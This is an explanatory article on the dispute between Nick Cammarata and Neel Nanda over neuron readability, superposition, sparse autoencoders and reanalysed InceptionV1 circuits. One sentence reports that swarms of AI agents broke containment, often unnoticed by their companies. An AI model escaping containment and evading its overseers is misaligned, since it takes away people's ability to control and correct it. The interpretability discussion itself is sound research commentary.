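# Neel Nanda's dispute with Nick Cammarata over whether AI neurons are readable

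## Neurons, polysemanticity and superposition

Neel Nanda and Nick Cammarata disagree about how hard it is to read the inner workings of a modern AI model. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, argued that people can understand most of a model's neurons directly. He also argued that "superposition", the leading explanation for neurons that had seemed hard to interpret, was a misreading of the cases that made it famous. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, replied that superposition is real. According to a news summary, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture.

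Nanda and Cammarata work in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. A network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, come from training rather than from a programmer. Nobody labels the numbers computed between input and output, so researchers who want to know what a network is computing have to work out what those numbers stand for. The obvious place to start is the neuron.

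### Neurons in image networks

In an image network, a neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to it, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. When it is large, researchers say the neuron fires.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described many such neurons in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. Some fire on curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation, and together they cover every orientation. A more complex neuron fires on dog heads, whichever way the dog is facing, and the network builds it from neurons for eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

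Their case for the curve detectors illustrates what it takes to claim to know what a neuron does. They collected the photographs that made the neuron fire most, generated new images to maximize its activation, and tested it on drawn curves at many angles. They traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used it. Finally, they set the weights of a replacement by hand, using only their own understanding, and it behaved much like the original.

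### Neurons in language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each token has its own long vector of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it, so the vector carries information through the whole model. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each token separately through a wide hidden layer. The units of that hidden layer are the model's neurons. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, has 442,368 neurons across 36 layers, or 12,288 per layer, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, an online atlas of that model.

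Current models mostly use gated neurons. Write x for the residual stream at one token. The neuron's activation is then

activation = SiLU(gate · x) × (up · x)

where "gate" and "up" are two vectors of weights belonging to that neuron. The dot stands for the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results, which gives a large positive number when they point the same way and a large negative one when they point in opposite ways. SiLU is the function z / (1 + e^(−z)). For large positive z it is almost equal to z, for large negative z it is almost zero, and in between it dips slightly below zero, never lower than about −0.28. As Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, set out, the neuron then multiplies a third vector, its output vector, by the activation and adds the product to the residual stream. All three vectors stay fixed once training ends. Only the activation,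 a single number, changes from token to token.

Unlike a ReLU neuron, which can only be on or off, a gated neuron can either add its output vector or subtract it. Suppose gate · x is 3, so that SiLU gives about 2.86. If up · x is 2, the activation is about 5.7, and the neuron adds 5.7 times its output vector. If up · x is −2, it subtracts the same amount. Strong positive and strong negative activations have opposite effects on the model and may occur in unrelated contexts. Researchers therefore count the two signs separately and call each one a pole.

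Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate opens only for negative activations, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John, which illustrates that what a neuron responds to can differ from what it contributes. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares the two, sorting neurons by how closely the output vector matches the directions that the gate and up vectors detect.

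Even separating a neuron's positive and negative activations can be too coarse. An activation is positive when gate · x and up · x are both positive or both negative. Gerstner and Schütze looked at a neuron in the final layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector lines up with the word "again". When both numbers were negative, which happened 17.34 percent of the time, the strongest activations fell where "again" was a likely next word, for instance right after "once". When both were positive, they found no obvious pattern. So whether the neuron's positive activations looked readable depended on the signs of gate · x and up · x.

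### Polysemanticity is an observation

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A well-known example is an InceptionV1 neuron that fires on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed more polysemantic, and early attempts to score them found few that anyone could explain.

Polysemanticity is a serious obstacle for anyone hoping to trace a network's reasoning neuron by neuron. Olah and colleagues argue that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider one at a time.

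The definition depends on the word "appear", and how a neuron's responses appear depends on what the observer knows. In a comment on the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a reader imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and is studying a part of a model that tracks entropy. Its activation rises when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, so the researcher labels it polysemantic, though it tracks one quantity. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, similarly argues that responses that look unrelated may share a regularity that shows up only once one understands the computation they serve.

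The post gives an example of a neuron that can look polysemantic for reasons unrelated to a shortage of neurons. A small ReLU network that has to multiply two inputs, x and y, can do so by approximating (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracting the second from the first, since the exact difference is xy. Some of its neurons will respond to x + y. Someone who varies one input at a time will see such a neuron fire when either x or y is large, and may conclude that it represents two separate features. But the network is handling only two quantities and has plenty of neurons for both. The post also says that networks might encode information in non-linear ways, or memorize data in something like a binary code with no meaningful features, though its author doubts that training would produce the more extreme versions. The author still thinks that superposition probably causes a substantial share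 of the polysemanticity seen in practice.

Nanda made the same distinction well before the dispute, writing in a glossary of the field, which the post quotes, that superposition among neurons implies polysemanticity but polysemanticity does not imply superposition. The distinction limits what either side can conclude from a single neuron. Mixed responses do not establish superposition, and finding another cause for them in one neuron does not rule out superposition elsewhere.

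### Superposition is one explanation

The superposition hypothesis concerns features, the properties of the input that a network represents, such as a curve, a dog snout or the name of a particular person. The field has no agreed definition of "feature". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses a slightly circular definition, in which a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The paper also assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, so when several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

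On this picture, a layer with 1,000 neurons has room for at most 1,000 features at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than this by giving them directions that are only nearly at right angles. The number of such directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. Because these directions overlap slightly, features interfere with one another, so when one is present, others seem to be slightly present too. If a layer holds more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature, which makes them polysemantic.

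The idea of superposition predates 2022. Olah and colleagues had already used the word for circuits that seemed to spread a feature over many neurons, and others had proposed something similar for the vectors that represent words. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues gave the first full statement of the idea and showed superposition arising in networks small enough to check completely.

Their simplest model must compress five features into two numbers, then recover all five. Each feature is absent with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the list of features x by a matrix W to get two hidden numbers, h = Wx, and reconstructs the features as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is an adjustable offset. Each column of W is one feature's direction, an arrow in a plane. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and counts errors on some features more heavily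 than on others.

Without the ReLU, the model does best by keeping the two most important features and dropping the rest. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on how often the features occur. The middle column below gives probabilities calculated on the assumption that the features occur independently, and the right-hand column gives what Elhage and colleagues found.

| How often each feature is absent | Chance that two or more of the five are present | What the trained model stored |
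|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% of the time | 26% | Four features, in two pairs of opposite arrows |
| 90% of the time | 8% | All five, as the points of a pentagon |

Neighbouring arrows in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart. The overlap between two arrows of length one is the cosine of the angle between them, so neighbouring arrows overlap by 0.31 and arrows two steps apart by −0.81. If the first feature is present at full strength and the others are absent, reading the two hidden numbers along each of the five arrows in turn gives 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. A small negative offset can remove the two false readings of 0.31. The offset also lowers the true reading, but slightly longer arrows make up for that, so the model recovers one feature out of five from two numbers.

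If the first and third features are present together, their arrows, which are 144 degrees apart, nearly cancel, and each feature reads as only 0.19. The second feature is absent, but its arrow lies between the other two, so it reads as 0.62 and the model's output would indicate the wrong feature.

Whether the arrangement is worthwhile therefore depends on how often such collisions happen. When each feature is present 10 percent of the time, two or more coincide on about 8 percent of inputs. If each were present only 1 percent of the time, that would fall to about one input in a thousand. Elhage and colleagues make the same point by splitting the model's average error into terms for inputs with no features present, one feature, two features and so on. As features get rarer, the one-feature term becomes much larger than the terms for multiple features, and when only one feature is present,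 the ReLU prevents negative interference from adding any error.

The superposition hypothesis is plausible for language models because they store information about many things that rarely come up. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example, since they have modest public profiles and their names presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the regime as one where far fewer features are active at any moment than there are neurons, and there are far fewer neurons than features in total. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions of their own.

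### Superposition in the residual stream and in neurons

The pentagon is weaker evidence about neurons than it may seem, because the two hidden numbers in that model do not pass through an activation function, so nothing makes their axes special. The model would work equally well if the whole pentagon were rotated. The residual stream has no special axes either, so there is no particular reason to expect its individual entries to mean anything, and it makes little sense to ask whether one of them is readable.

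MLP neurons are different because the activation function acts on each of them separately. This encourages features to align with neurons during training but doesn't guarantee that they will. Elhage and colleagues say such a layer has a privileged basis, and they describe one force that pulls features into alignment with neurons and another, superposition, that pulls them out of it.

Elhage and colleagues also trained a small model to compute the absolute values of 100 features using 40 ReLU neurons. An exact solution takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could compute only 20 features exactly. When the features were common, each neuron served a single feature. When they were rare enough, neurons responded to mixtures of features, and the model computed useful approximations for more features than it had neurons. At intermediate frequencies,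 many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with smaller weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its primary feature, while its weaker activations would come from a mix of features. They noticed that this resembles what people had reported from real language models. Someone who looks only at neurons' strongest activations could therefore find them readable even where superposition is present.

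A network might use superposition in its residual stream but hardly at all in its neurons. Linsefors (2026) takes roughly this view in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. The toy models cannot settle this, because they show only that superposition can arise when features are rare and space is limited. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

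### Sparse autoencoders

If neurons hold features in superposition, studying them one at a time will not work. Rotating the axes will not work either, because there are more features than axes. Elhage and colleagues saw three options. Researchers could train models that avoid superposition, though these would probably perform much worse. They could take an ordinary model and work out its feature directions afterwards. Or they could combine the two approaches. Elhage and colleagues cared about this for safety reasons. A complete list of a model's features would help researchers argue that the model lacks the machinery for, say, deliberate deception, but they cannot make such a list while the features remain mixed together.

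The field mostly chose to work out the directions afterwards, and its main tool became the sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller-purpose network trained on the activations of the first. It takes an activation vector a, say the outputs of all the neurons in one MLP block, and computes a much longer list of numbers f, one for each entry in a learned dictionary of directions. It then tries to rebuild a by adding up the dictionary directions in the amounts that f gives. In the basic version, training minimizes

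(error in rebuilding a)² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

where λ sets how heavily the second term counts. The entries of f cannot be negative, so the second term pushes most of them to zero. What remains, if all goes well, is a description of each activation in terms of a few dictionary entries, and researchers then try to interpret those entries in place of the neurons.

The pentagon shows why the second term is needed. An autoencoder with a five-entry dictionary could rebuild the second feature's arrow with zero error either by using that arrow once or by adding the two neighbouring arrows, each scaled to 1.62 times its length. The single arrow adds 1 to the penalty and the pair adds 3.24, so training favours the single arrow, which matches what was in the input. The method assumes that the simplest combination is the true one, which is reasonable when features rarely occur together and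 less so when they often do.

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders study an approximation of the network, and they have to choose the size of its dictionary in advance. Gerstner and Schütze point to several studies from 2025 in which these tools did not always beat simpler baselines. Cammarata objects to the extra step itself. Under the superposition hypothesis, researchers have to untangle the network before they can study it, and if the hypothesis is wrong, they have been working on a copy when they could have worked on the original. According to Shone and Dunlap, by November 2026 most interpretability tools relied on learned features, directions in the residual stream or separate models that describe activations in words, and few relied on neurons.

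The case for going back to neurons predates Cammarata's essay. Some months earlier, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing a language model's computations as the features that sparse autoencoders learn.

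## What Cammarata claimed and what Nanda disputed

Cammarata helped create the view he now rejects. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that introduced superposition as an explanation for tangled circuits. Its one example of superposition came from a circuit that he and his co-author Chris Olah had found the year before. At OpenAI he later started a project that used language models to explain neurons in other language models. He recalls in his essay that, by the project's most generous measure, about 1.7 percent of the neurons were interpretable. He had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article about the essay.

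Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour through the computations inside it. Ten months before Cammarata's essay, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". They would instead work directly on problems they considered critical to artificial general intelligence going well, and measure their progress empirically. The team had also published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, so Nanda was not an advocate of the method Cammarata wants to replace when the dispute began.

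### October 2026

Cammarata published the nearly 26,000-word essay on 15 October, and it spread quickly. Landymore (2026) reported in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised it and that a prominent OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, *MIT Technology Review* interviewed Cammarata the day after the essay drew wide attention. The magazine's article appeared on 19 October and included Nanda's verdict on the work.

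Cammarata's essay probably benefited from its timing. Over the summer, the public had learned that swarms of AI agents from leading companies had broken containment, often without the companies noticing. *Media Monitor* describes an industry eager for better oversight of its technology, and the essay suggested that people might be able to see what a model was doing by looking inside it.

On 20 October, Manzon (2026) presented the disagreement as a public fight in an *International Business Times* article whose headline begins "Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'". Cammarata had told *MIT Technology Review* that he and his colleagues would soon publish technical results on modern language models. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published these results on 10 November.

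### Cammarata's argument

Cammarata argues against a picture of superposition in which a network with enough neurons groups related things together, so that one neuron might respond to many kinds of car. On this view, when the network runs out of neurons, a second learning principle takes over and the network starts "folding unrelated things together, simply because they don't interfere". Many foldings would work almost equally well, so the one that training produces is close to arbitrary, and a researcher who knows one thing a neuron responds to can infer almost nothing about the others.

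Cammarata thinks the first principle is enough. On his account, a network short of neurons uses coarser categories, with a single neuron for cars in general where a larger network would have separate neurons for many specific cars. His account therefore predicts that neurons in small networks should be coarse but coherent, while the superposition account predicts that they should mix unrelated concepts.

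His argument has five steps.

1. **Researchers misread the classic examples.** The neuron that fired on both cats and cars was responding to a V shape that they share. The 2019 circuit seemed to store a car feature across several dog neurons for later neurons to recover, but no later neuron reads that combination.
2. **Old architectures and weak tools caused the rest of the mess.** Design flaws in InceptionV1 overloaded its later layers, and the tools of the time made those layers look even less coherent. Engineers have since changed network designs to help deep layers learn, which also happened to make them easier to interpret.
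3. **Most neurons in current language models have one main job.** In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that this holds for roughly 90 percent of poles, and that another 7 percent or so have two related jobs.
4. **The things that share a neuron are usually related.** Cammarata calls the process behind this recursive generalization: as a neuron grows during training, it sprouts offshoots as a branch does. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy" at all.
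5. **Researchers can therefore study networks directly.** They can look at neurons and the circuits that connect them, and test explanations by experiment, without first training a second model to untangle the first.

The first two steps remove old reasons for believing in superposition, but they don't show that it is absent. If the 2019 circuit was an error, the field accepted superposition partly because of a bad example. Cammarata adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the right shape. That is a fair complaint about the evidence from image models, but it doesn't apply to the toy models, where Elhage and colleagues chose the features themselves.

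The positive case rests on steps 3 and 4, and Cammarata puts much more weight on step 4. He doubts that much in interpretability depends on the exact share of neurons with a single function. He cares more about "why things share a neuron in the first place". Someone who knows that a neuron grew from "iy" to "diy" can make sense of its response to "do it yourself" and guess where else to look. If the grouping were arbitrary, each response would be a separate fact, and studying the known ones would not help find the next.

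Step 5 also depends on this. Cammarata grants that if a network really is knotted, training a second model may be the only option. So his case against sparse autoencoders holds only to the extent that he is right about what shares a neuron.

### Cammarata's concessions

Cammarata labels the essay an "informal research essay and working hypothesis", and he hedges its numbers more than many of its admirers did. About 2 to 4 percent of the poles in the Qwen3-32B audits are not yet understood. The share with one main job depends on how far into a neuron's weak activations one looks, how deep the neuron is in the network, and what counts as one job. For example, two closely related idioms in different languages could count as one job or two. An earlier version of the essay had no overall score, but early reviewers felt unanchored without one, so he added one. He asks readers to treat the score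 as a rough indication of the kind of network they are dealing with, and warns against optimizing it.

He also reports that his tools make mistakes, and in his experience these often make neurons look messier than they are. An automated check assigned "unrelated jobs" to a neuron for the Titanic. When he inspected it, the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the check had missed because it covered only the preceding text. In the sets of neurons he examined more closely, nearer 97 percent were not arbitrary mixtures. But these samples were small, and the figure covers only strong activations. Cammarata's account predicts a high score on strong activations, but one of the toy models showed that superposition can be confined largely to a neuron's weaker activations, and the score does not rule that out.

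In the interview he also acknowledged that some people had taken his claims too far, and that the good news had limits and was not a full solution. According to *Media Monitor*, he accepted that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

The concession about combinations is the most important, because the step from readable neurons to a readable network depends on it. Suppose one neuron fires on French, another fires on legal language, and a later neuron fires only when both do. A researcher who knows what the first two respond to can guess that the third detects French legal writing. Such combinations are harmless, and Cammarata would call them ordinary composition. But a pattern across many neurons is a problem if it represents something none of them suggests individually. Cammarata and Olah thought they had found a pattern like this in 2019, when they saw the representation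 of a car spread across neurons for dogs. If language models contain many of these patterns, a researcher could label every neuron accurately and still miss part of what the model represents.

Checking every combination of neurons is impractical. A single layer of Qwen3-8B has 12,288 neurons, which form more than 75 million pairs, not counting larger groups. Most of these combinations presumably mean nothing. Cammarata's reason for dismissing the 2019 circuit suggests narrowing the search by treating a combination as important only if something later in the network uses it. To apply that test, researchers have to trace connections between neurons, because descriptions of when each neuron fires are not enough.

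### Nanda's reply

Nanda's reported remarks are much shorter than the essay they respond to, and none of them amounts to an argument.

- Superposition is real. This is his only reported remark about how networks work, and it does not specify which networks or which part of them. It is absent from both summaries of the *MIT Technology Review* article, so it has no reported date or setting there.
- The work is interesting, but it does not much change the overall outlook for interpretability. *MIT Technology Review* reported this on 19 October. The phrase "not a significant update" comes from a paraphrase in *Media Monitor*, so nobody should lean hard on the word "significant".
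- The claim stretches the word "readable" too far. This comes from the subheading of the *International Business Times* article by Manzon, published on 20 October, and again the phrasing is the outlet's.

The two summaries attribute no evidence to Nanda, such as an experiment, a measurement of superposition in a working model or a neuron that Cammarata had misdescribed. Nanda could still be right, and journalists who ask for a reaction often print only one sentence of it. But a detailed case against Cammarata has to come from other people's work, and Nanda might not endorse all of it.

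### Where the two positions conflict

Cammarata and Nanda disagree most obviously about superposition, but less than it seems. Cammarata claims most firmly that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, while Nanda claims that superposition is real. Both can be right, because superposition can occur in other models even if it never occurred in InceptionV1.

Cammarata and Nanda may also be using the word "superposition" differently. Cammarata means a tendency to fold unrelated things into the same neuron. Elhage and colleagues use a broader definition that also covers the residual stream, which has no neurons. Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. Someone with that view can agree with Nanda that superposition is real and with Cammarata that it doesn't occur in neurons. Nanda's reported remarks don't indicate whether he would accept this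 division.

Nanda does not dispute the claims about image models. He could accept that researchers misread the cat-and-car neuron and the 2019 circuit, and that InceptionV1 was a badly designed network, without contradicting any of his known statements. His glossary already allowed for polysemanticity without superposition. The toy models would still show that training can produce superposition, regardless of what happened in one image model.

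For language models, the objection about the word "readable" applies to Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job. Nanda could accept that about 90 percent of poles have one main job by Cammarata's standard and still deny that this makes them readable. One could reasonably also require, for example, that a readable neuron's description predict its weak activations as well as its strong ones, or that it cover the neuron's effect on later layers. Cammarata's own remarks on thresholds show how much room there is for such a disagreement. The dispute is partly about a word, but the appropriate standard depends on what researchers want to do with the description.

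Nanda has no reported view on whether the features that share a neuron are usually related, which is the step Cammarata cares about most. If Nanda thinks superposition is common among the MLP neurons of language models, he has to reject the claim that they are. If he thinks superposition occurs there occasionally, or mainly in the residual stream, he can accept the claim, since "usually" allows exceptions. The question is how often unrelated features share a neuron, and only Cammarata has offered a number.

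Cammarata and Nanda disagree most clearly about what follows for the field. Cammarata thinks the outlook for mechanistic interpretability "may be far better than I'd feared", while Nanda sees no significant change. But each is describing a change from what he believed before, and Cammarata had been deeply pessimistic about neurons. Someone who already thought many neurons were fairly readable would have less reason to update, and the circuit-tracing results of Arora and colleagues had given some reason to think so months before the essay.

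Nanda's verdict could also mean that he doubts how much readable neurons would help. His team's 2025 statement fits this reading better, although it predates the essay. Nanda and colleagues had already decided to put practical problems ahead of reverse-engineering. They would welcome a discovery that makes reverse-engineering easier, but it would change the big picture for them only if it also helped solve those problems. On this reading, Nanda's verdict could still stand even if all of Cammarata's claims about neurons are correct.

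If Nanda thinks neurons are less readable than Cammarata believes, better tests of neuron descriptions could change his mind. If he instead thinks readable neurons are of limited use, such tests would make little difference. Cammarata would then have to show that reading neurons lets researchers do something they could not do before, such as catch a dangerous behaviour that other methods miss.

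## Evidence from image models

Cammarata bases his case about image models on new readings of two examples from *Zoom In* and on a retrained version of InceptionV1. Nanda has no reported view on this evidence, so the objections come from older papers and from the logic of the experiments.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The neuron is unit 55 in mixed4e, one of InceptionV1's later layers. *Feature Visualization* (2017) showed it responding to cats, foxes and cars, and suggested that neurons might not be the right units for understanding a network. Three years later, Olah and colleagues, Cammarata among them, wrote that it responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They ruled out a shared cause, writing that the neuron "isn't responding to some commonality of cars and cat faces". They thought it detected eyes and whiskers, furry legs and, separately, shiny car fronts.

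They based this on feature visualization, a technique for generating an image that activates a chosen neuron. The researcher starts from random noise, calculates how a slight change in each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, adjusts all the pixels to raise it, and repeats this many times. A photograph of a cat might activate the neuron because of anything in the photograph, such as a sofa. The optimizer, however, should add only what raises the activation, so Olah and colleagues treated whiskers in a generated image as evidence that the neuron detects whiskers.

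Without constraints, the optimizer produces fine-grained noise that excites the neuron but has no recognizable pattern. Researchers penalize fine detail, or jitter, rotate and rescale the image at every step to favor patterns that still excite the neuron after these changes. A single image may also show only one of several things that excite the neuron, so the 2017 article generated several images at once and optimized them to differ from one another.

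That method corrected at least one mistake. The ordinary visualization of a neuron in an earlier layer looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The more varied images suggested that the neuron responded to fur texture instead, and the photographs that activated it included one of a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. But *Feature Visualization* also warned that rewarding difference can make unrelated things, such as eyes, appear in the images. The eyes in the pictures of unit 55 were therefore weaker evidence than they seemed.

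Cammarata now thinks that unit 55 detects a V shape. According to 高 (2026), in the Chinese technology press article *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, the unit is excited by pointed fox faces, jets of flame, the tapering fronts of cars and the V-shaped sprays of water from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels inhibit it. InceptionV1's neurons use ReLU, so later layers never receive that negative response. The response is still evidence about the neuron's weights, because round outlines lower the weighted sum that V shapes raise.

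According to 高, the old images misled people because the training photographs contain so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in the results. Cammarata's team adjusted the constraints so that the optimizer would follow how real images activate the neuron. They also looked for whatever suppressed the neuron most. However, *Feature Visualization* notes that stronger constraints give more realistic pictures but risk bringing back the misleading correlations that generated images were supposed to avoid.

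*What are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes a way to decide between the two readings. If a neuron that fires on cats and cars is detecting "sleekness", snakes and ferrets should excite it too. The explainer reports that researchers had tried experiments like this on such neurons and that only cats and cars excited them. Flames and water jets are counterexamples to that report if they excite the neuron about as strongly as cats do. Foxes add little new evidence, since the 2017 caption already included them.

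It also matters whether Cammarata's team predicted the flames and jets or found them first and then thought of the V. If they found them first, a believer in superposition could add flames to the list of unrelated things the neuron responds to. People are good at finding common properties after the fact. *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) shows an image-model neuron that responds to mazes and hairy dogs. The neuron may well be detecting the dense, winding lines found in both, but an explanation isn't more likely to be true because it is easy to think of.

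A fair test would use pictures that nobody had chosen with the neuron in mind. Suppose unit 55 fires strongly on 1 percent of ordinary photographs, and researchers show it pictures of 20 new V-shaped objects, such as open scissors and cocktail glasses. If the shape were irrelevant, the chance of five or more strong responses would be less than one in half a million. The test would also include cats without the V, such as a cat curled up asleep, which should not make the neuron fire strongly if it detects the V shape.

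Another test is to examine the neuron's inputs. Dreyer separates a neuron's responses by the circuits that produce them, and splits the maze-and-dog neuron into two "virtual" neurons this way. This method could show whether cats and cars excite unit 55 through the same earlier neurons, perhaps ones for slanting edges, or through separate groups for whiskers and headlights. If Cammarata's reading is right, the inputs should be shared. His reading also has to explain the cat legs, which are missing from 高's list of V shapes.

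Olah and colleagues tested their curve detectors more thoroughly than this. In *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up from the same project, they also sorted images at different activation levels to check whether the weaker responses revealed a second function. The same check would be useful for unit 55. If its strongest activations come from V shapes but its moderate ones come from the fur of cats in any posture, detecting V shapes is only part of what the neuron does.

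### The car-dog circuit

The other example in *Zoom In* starts with a car detector in mixed4c, two layers before unit 55. It responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car signal spreads into several neurons that appear to detect mainly dogs, and there seems to be no separate car detector.

Olah and colleagues found this mixing of cars and dogs striking because the network already had a neuron that responded only to cars, so the mixing evidently didn't come from a failure to distinguish the two. They proposed that it let the network use fewer neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, so a later layer could still determine which was present.

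For this to happen, something later in the network has to separate the two again. Suppose four neurons each respond to a different kind of dog, and a car excites the first two together. A later neuron could add the activations of those two, subtract those of the other two, and subtract a further 1.5. If each active neuron has an activation of 1, a car gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the later neuron fires. One kind of dog gives at most −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. The later neuron would be a car detector made out of dog neurons, and finding one would have been good evidence for superposition. Cammarata's essay reports that "nothing reads that combination".

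According to 高, his team reached this conclusion by having AI agents trace gradients through the circuit and ablate parts of it. Tracing a gradient means calculating how much a later neuron would respond to a small change in an earlier one. Ablating means switching the earlier neuron off and measuring what happens. The team concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and have two matching sides. A car seen from the front and a dog looking at the photographer both fit this description. The car signal picks up this pose information and continues into later circuits, some for cars and some for dogs.

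This account also explains why the neurons looked like dog detectors. The training set has far more dogs than cars, so the optimizer tends to get stuck on a picture of a dog. The 2017 article had explained more generally that when many different images are local optima, how the image is represented can change which one the optimizer reaches.

The claim that nothing uses the combination is easier to check than the V shape, because it concerns the network's weights, which anyone with a copy can inspect. A search for a single neuron in the next layer that uses the combination could still miss one several layers later, or a group of neurons that together recover the car signal.

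If these neurons detect pose, an owl facing the camera should excite them and a dog in profile should not. Cars in profile are a harder case because the weights from the car neuron are fixed, so a side-on car that excites the car neuron also raises the activation of the camera-facing neurons. If those neurons detect pose, other inputs must counteract this effect when the car is side-on, and researchers should be able to find those inputs.

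The network must still recognize the car. If the next layer has no car neuron and the camera-facing neurons also respond to dogs, other neurons have to carry the information that the object is a car. Cammarata calls this ordinary composition. Whether he is right depends on what each neuron contributes. "Faces the camera" and "has wheels" are meaningful parts of a description of a car, whereas "partly a poodle" and "partly a terrier" are not.

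### Retraining InceptionV1

Even if Cammarata is right about both examples, they cover only a few neurons, and almost all the neurons in InceptionV1's late layers were hard to read. Researchers at the time reportedly thought people could understand only about 5 percent of the neurons in the last layer. Cammarata remembers almost none being understandable. He has since retrained the network with newer design features, keeping its size and training data the same, and judges 99 to 100 percent of the new version's last-layer neurons "easily interpretable".

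Cammarata blames design problems that made the later layers "overflow". InceptionV1's lack of a residual stream may have caused this. Each layer receives only what the previous one passes on, so if the final layer needs something that an early layer detected, every layer in between has to use some of its capacity to carry it. If each result takes one neuron, a layer with 500 neurons that has to pass on 300 earlier results has room for only 200 new ones. Many of InceptionV1's branches also compress their input into a few channels before processing it further. In a network with a residual stream, earlier results can reach later layers without the layers in between having to reproduce them, and the training signal reaches early layers more directly.

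This explanation is plausible, but it is also compatible with the superposition hypothesis, which predicts that neurons will be shared when a layer has more things to represent than it has neurons. Both sides should therefore expect cleaner neurons if a new design relieves that pressure. The retraining shows that the mess depended on the design, but not whether the old neurons contained arbitrary mixtures or, as Cammarata believes, categories that had grown too far. A residual stream might even move the superposition out of the neurons and into the stream, a division Linsefors expects in transformers.

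Cammarata also retrained the old design and found that its deep layers were still messy. He followed the least legible neurons he could find, and they had been "overgrowing locally into reasonable, adjacent territory", an instance of what he calls recursive generalization. The retraining also helps with a weakness in the main comparison, which sets old judgments made with old tools against new judgments made with better ones. Since the old design still looks messy with the new tools, better tools cannot account for the whole improvement.

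But "reasonable, adjacent territory" is a flexible standard. To illustrate the idea, 高 describes a neuron that first responds to rapeseed flowers, then to yellow things and round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. Each step makes sense in hindsight, but with enough steps one could connect almost any two things. Records of the neuron during training help because they show whether it took those steps in that order. It would be stronger evidence if someone who saw only the early stages could predict where the neuron would spread next.

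### Smaller networks

Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. This result is more directly relevant to superposition, because the neurons in the smaller networks were coarse but coherent, as his account predicts.

In a more extreme version, Cammarata cut layer 3b, the early layer that contains the curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. He chose this network partly because signals cannot bypass the layer. All 10 neurons were readable. One detected curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others detected many kinds of round shape.

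This test is probably easier for Cammarata to pass than it looks. Superposition appeared in the toy models only when features were rare, and curves and edges appear in almost every photograph, so even someone who believes in superposition should expect little of it in layer 3b. Squeezing a late layer would be more informative, because most images lack the features found there, such as a particular breed of dog. The smallest networks in the 300-fold range come closer to this test, if the judgments of legibility cover their late layers.

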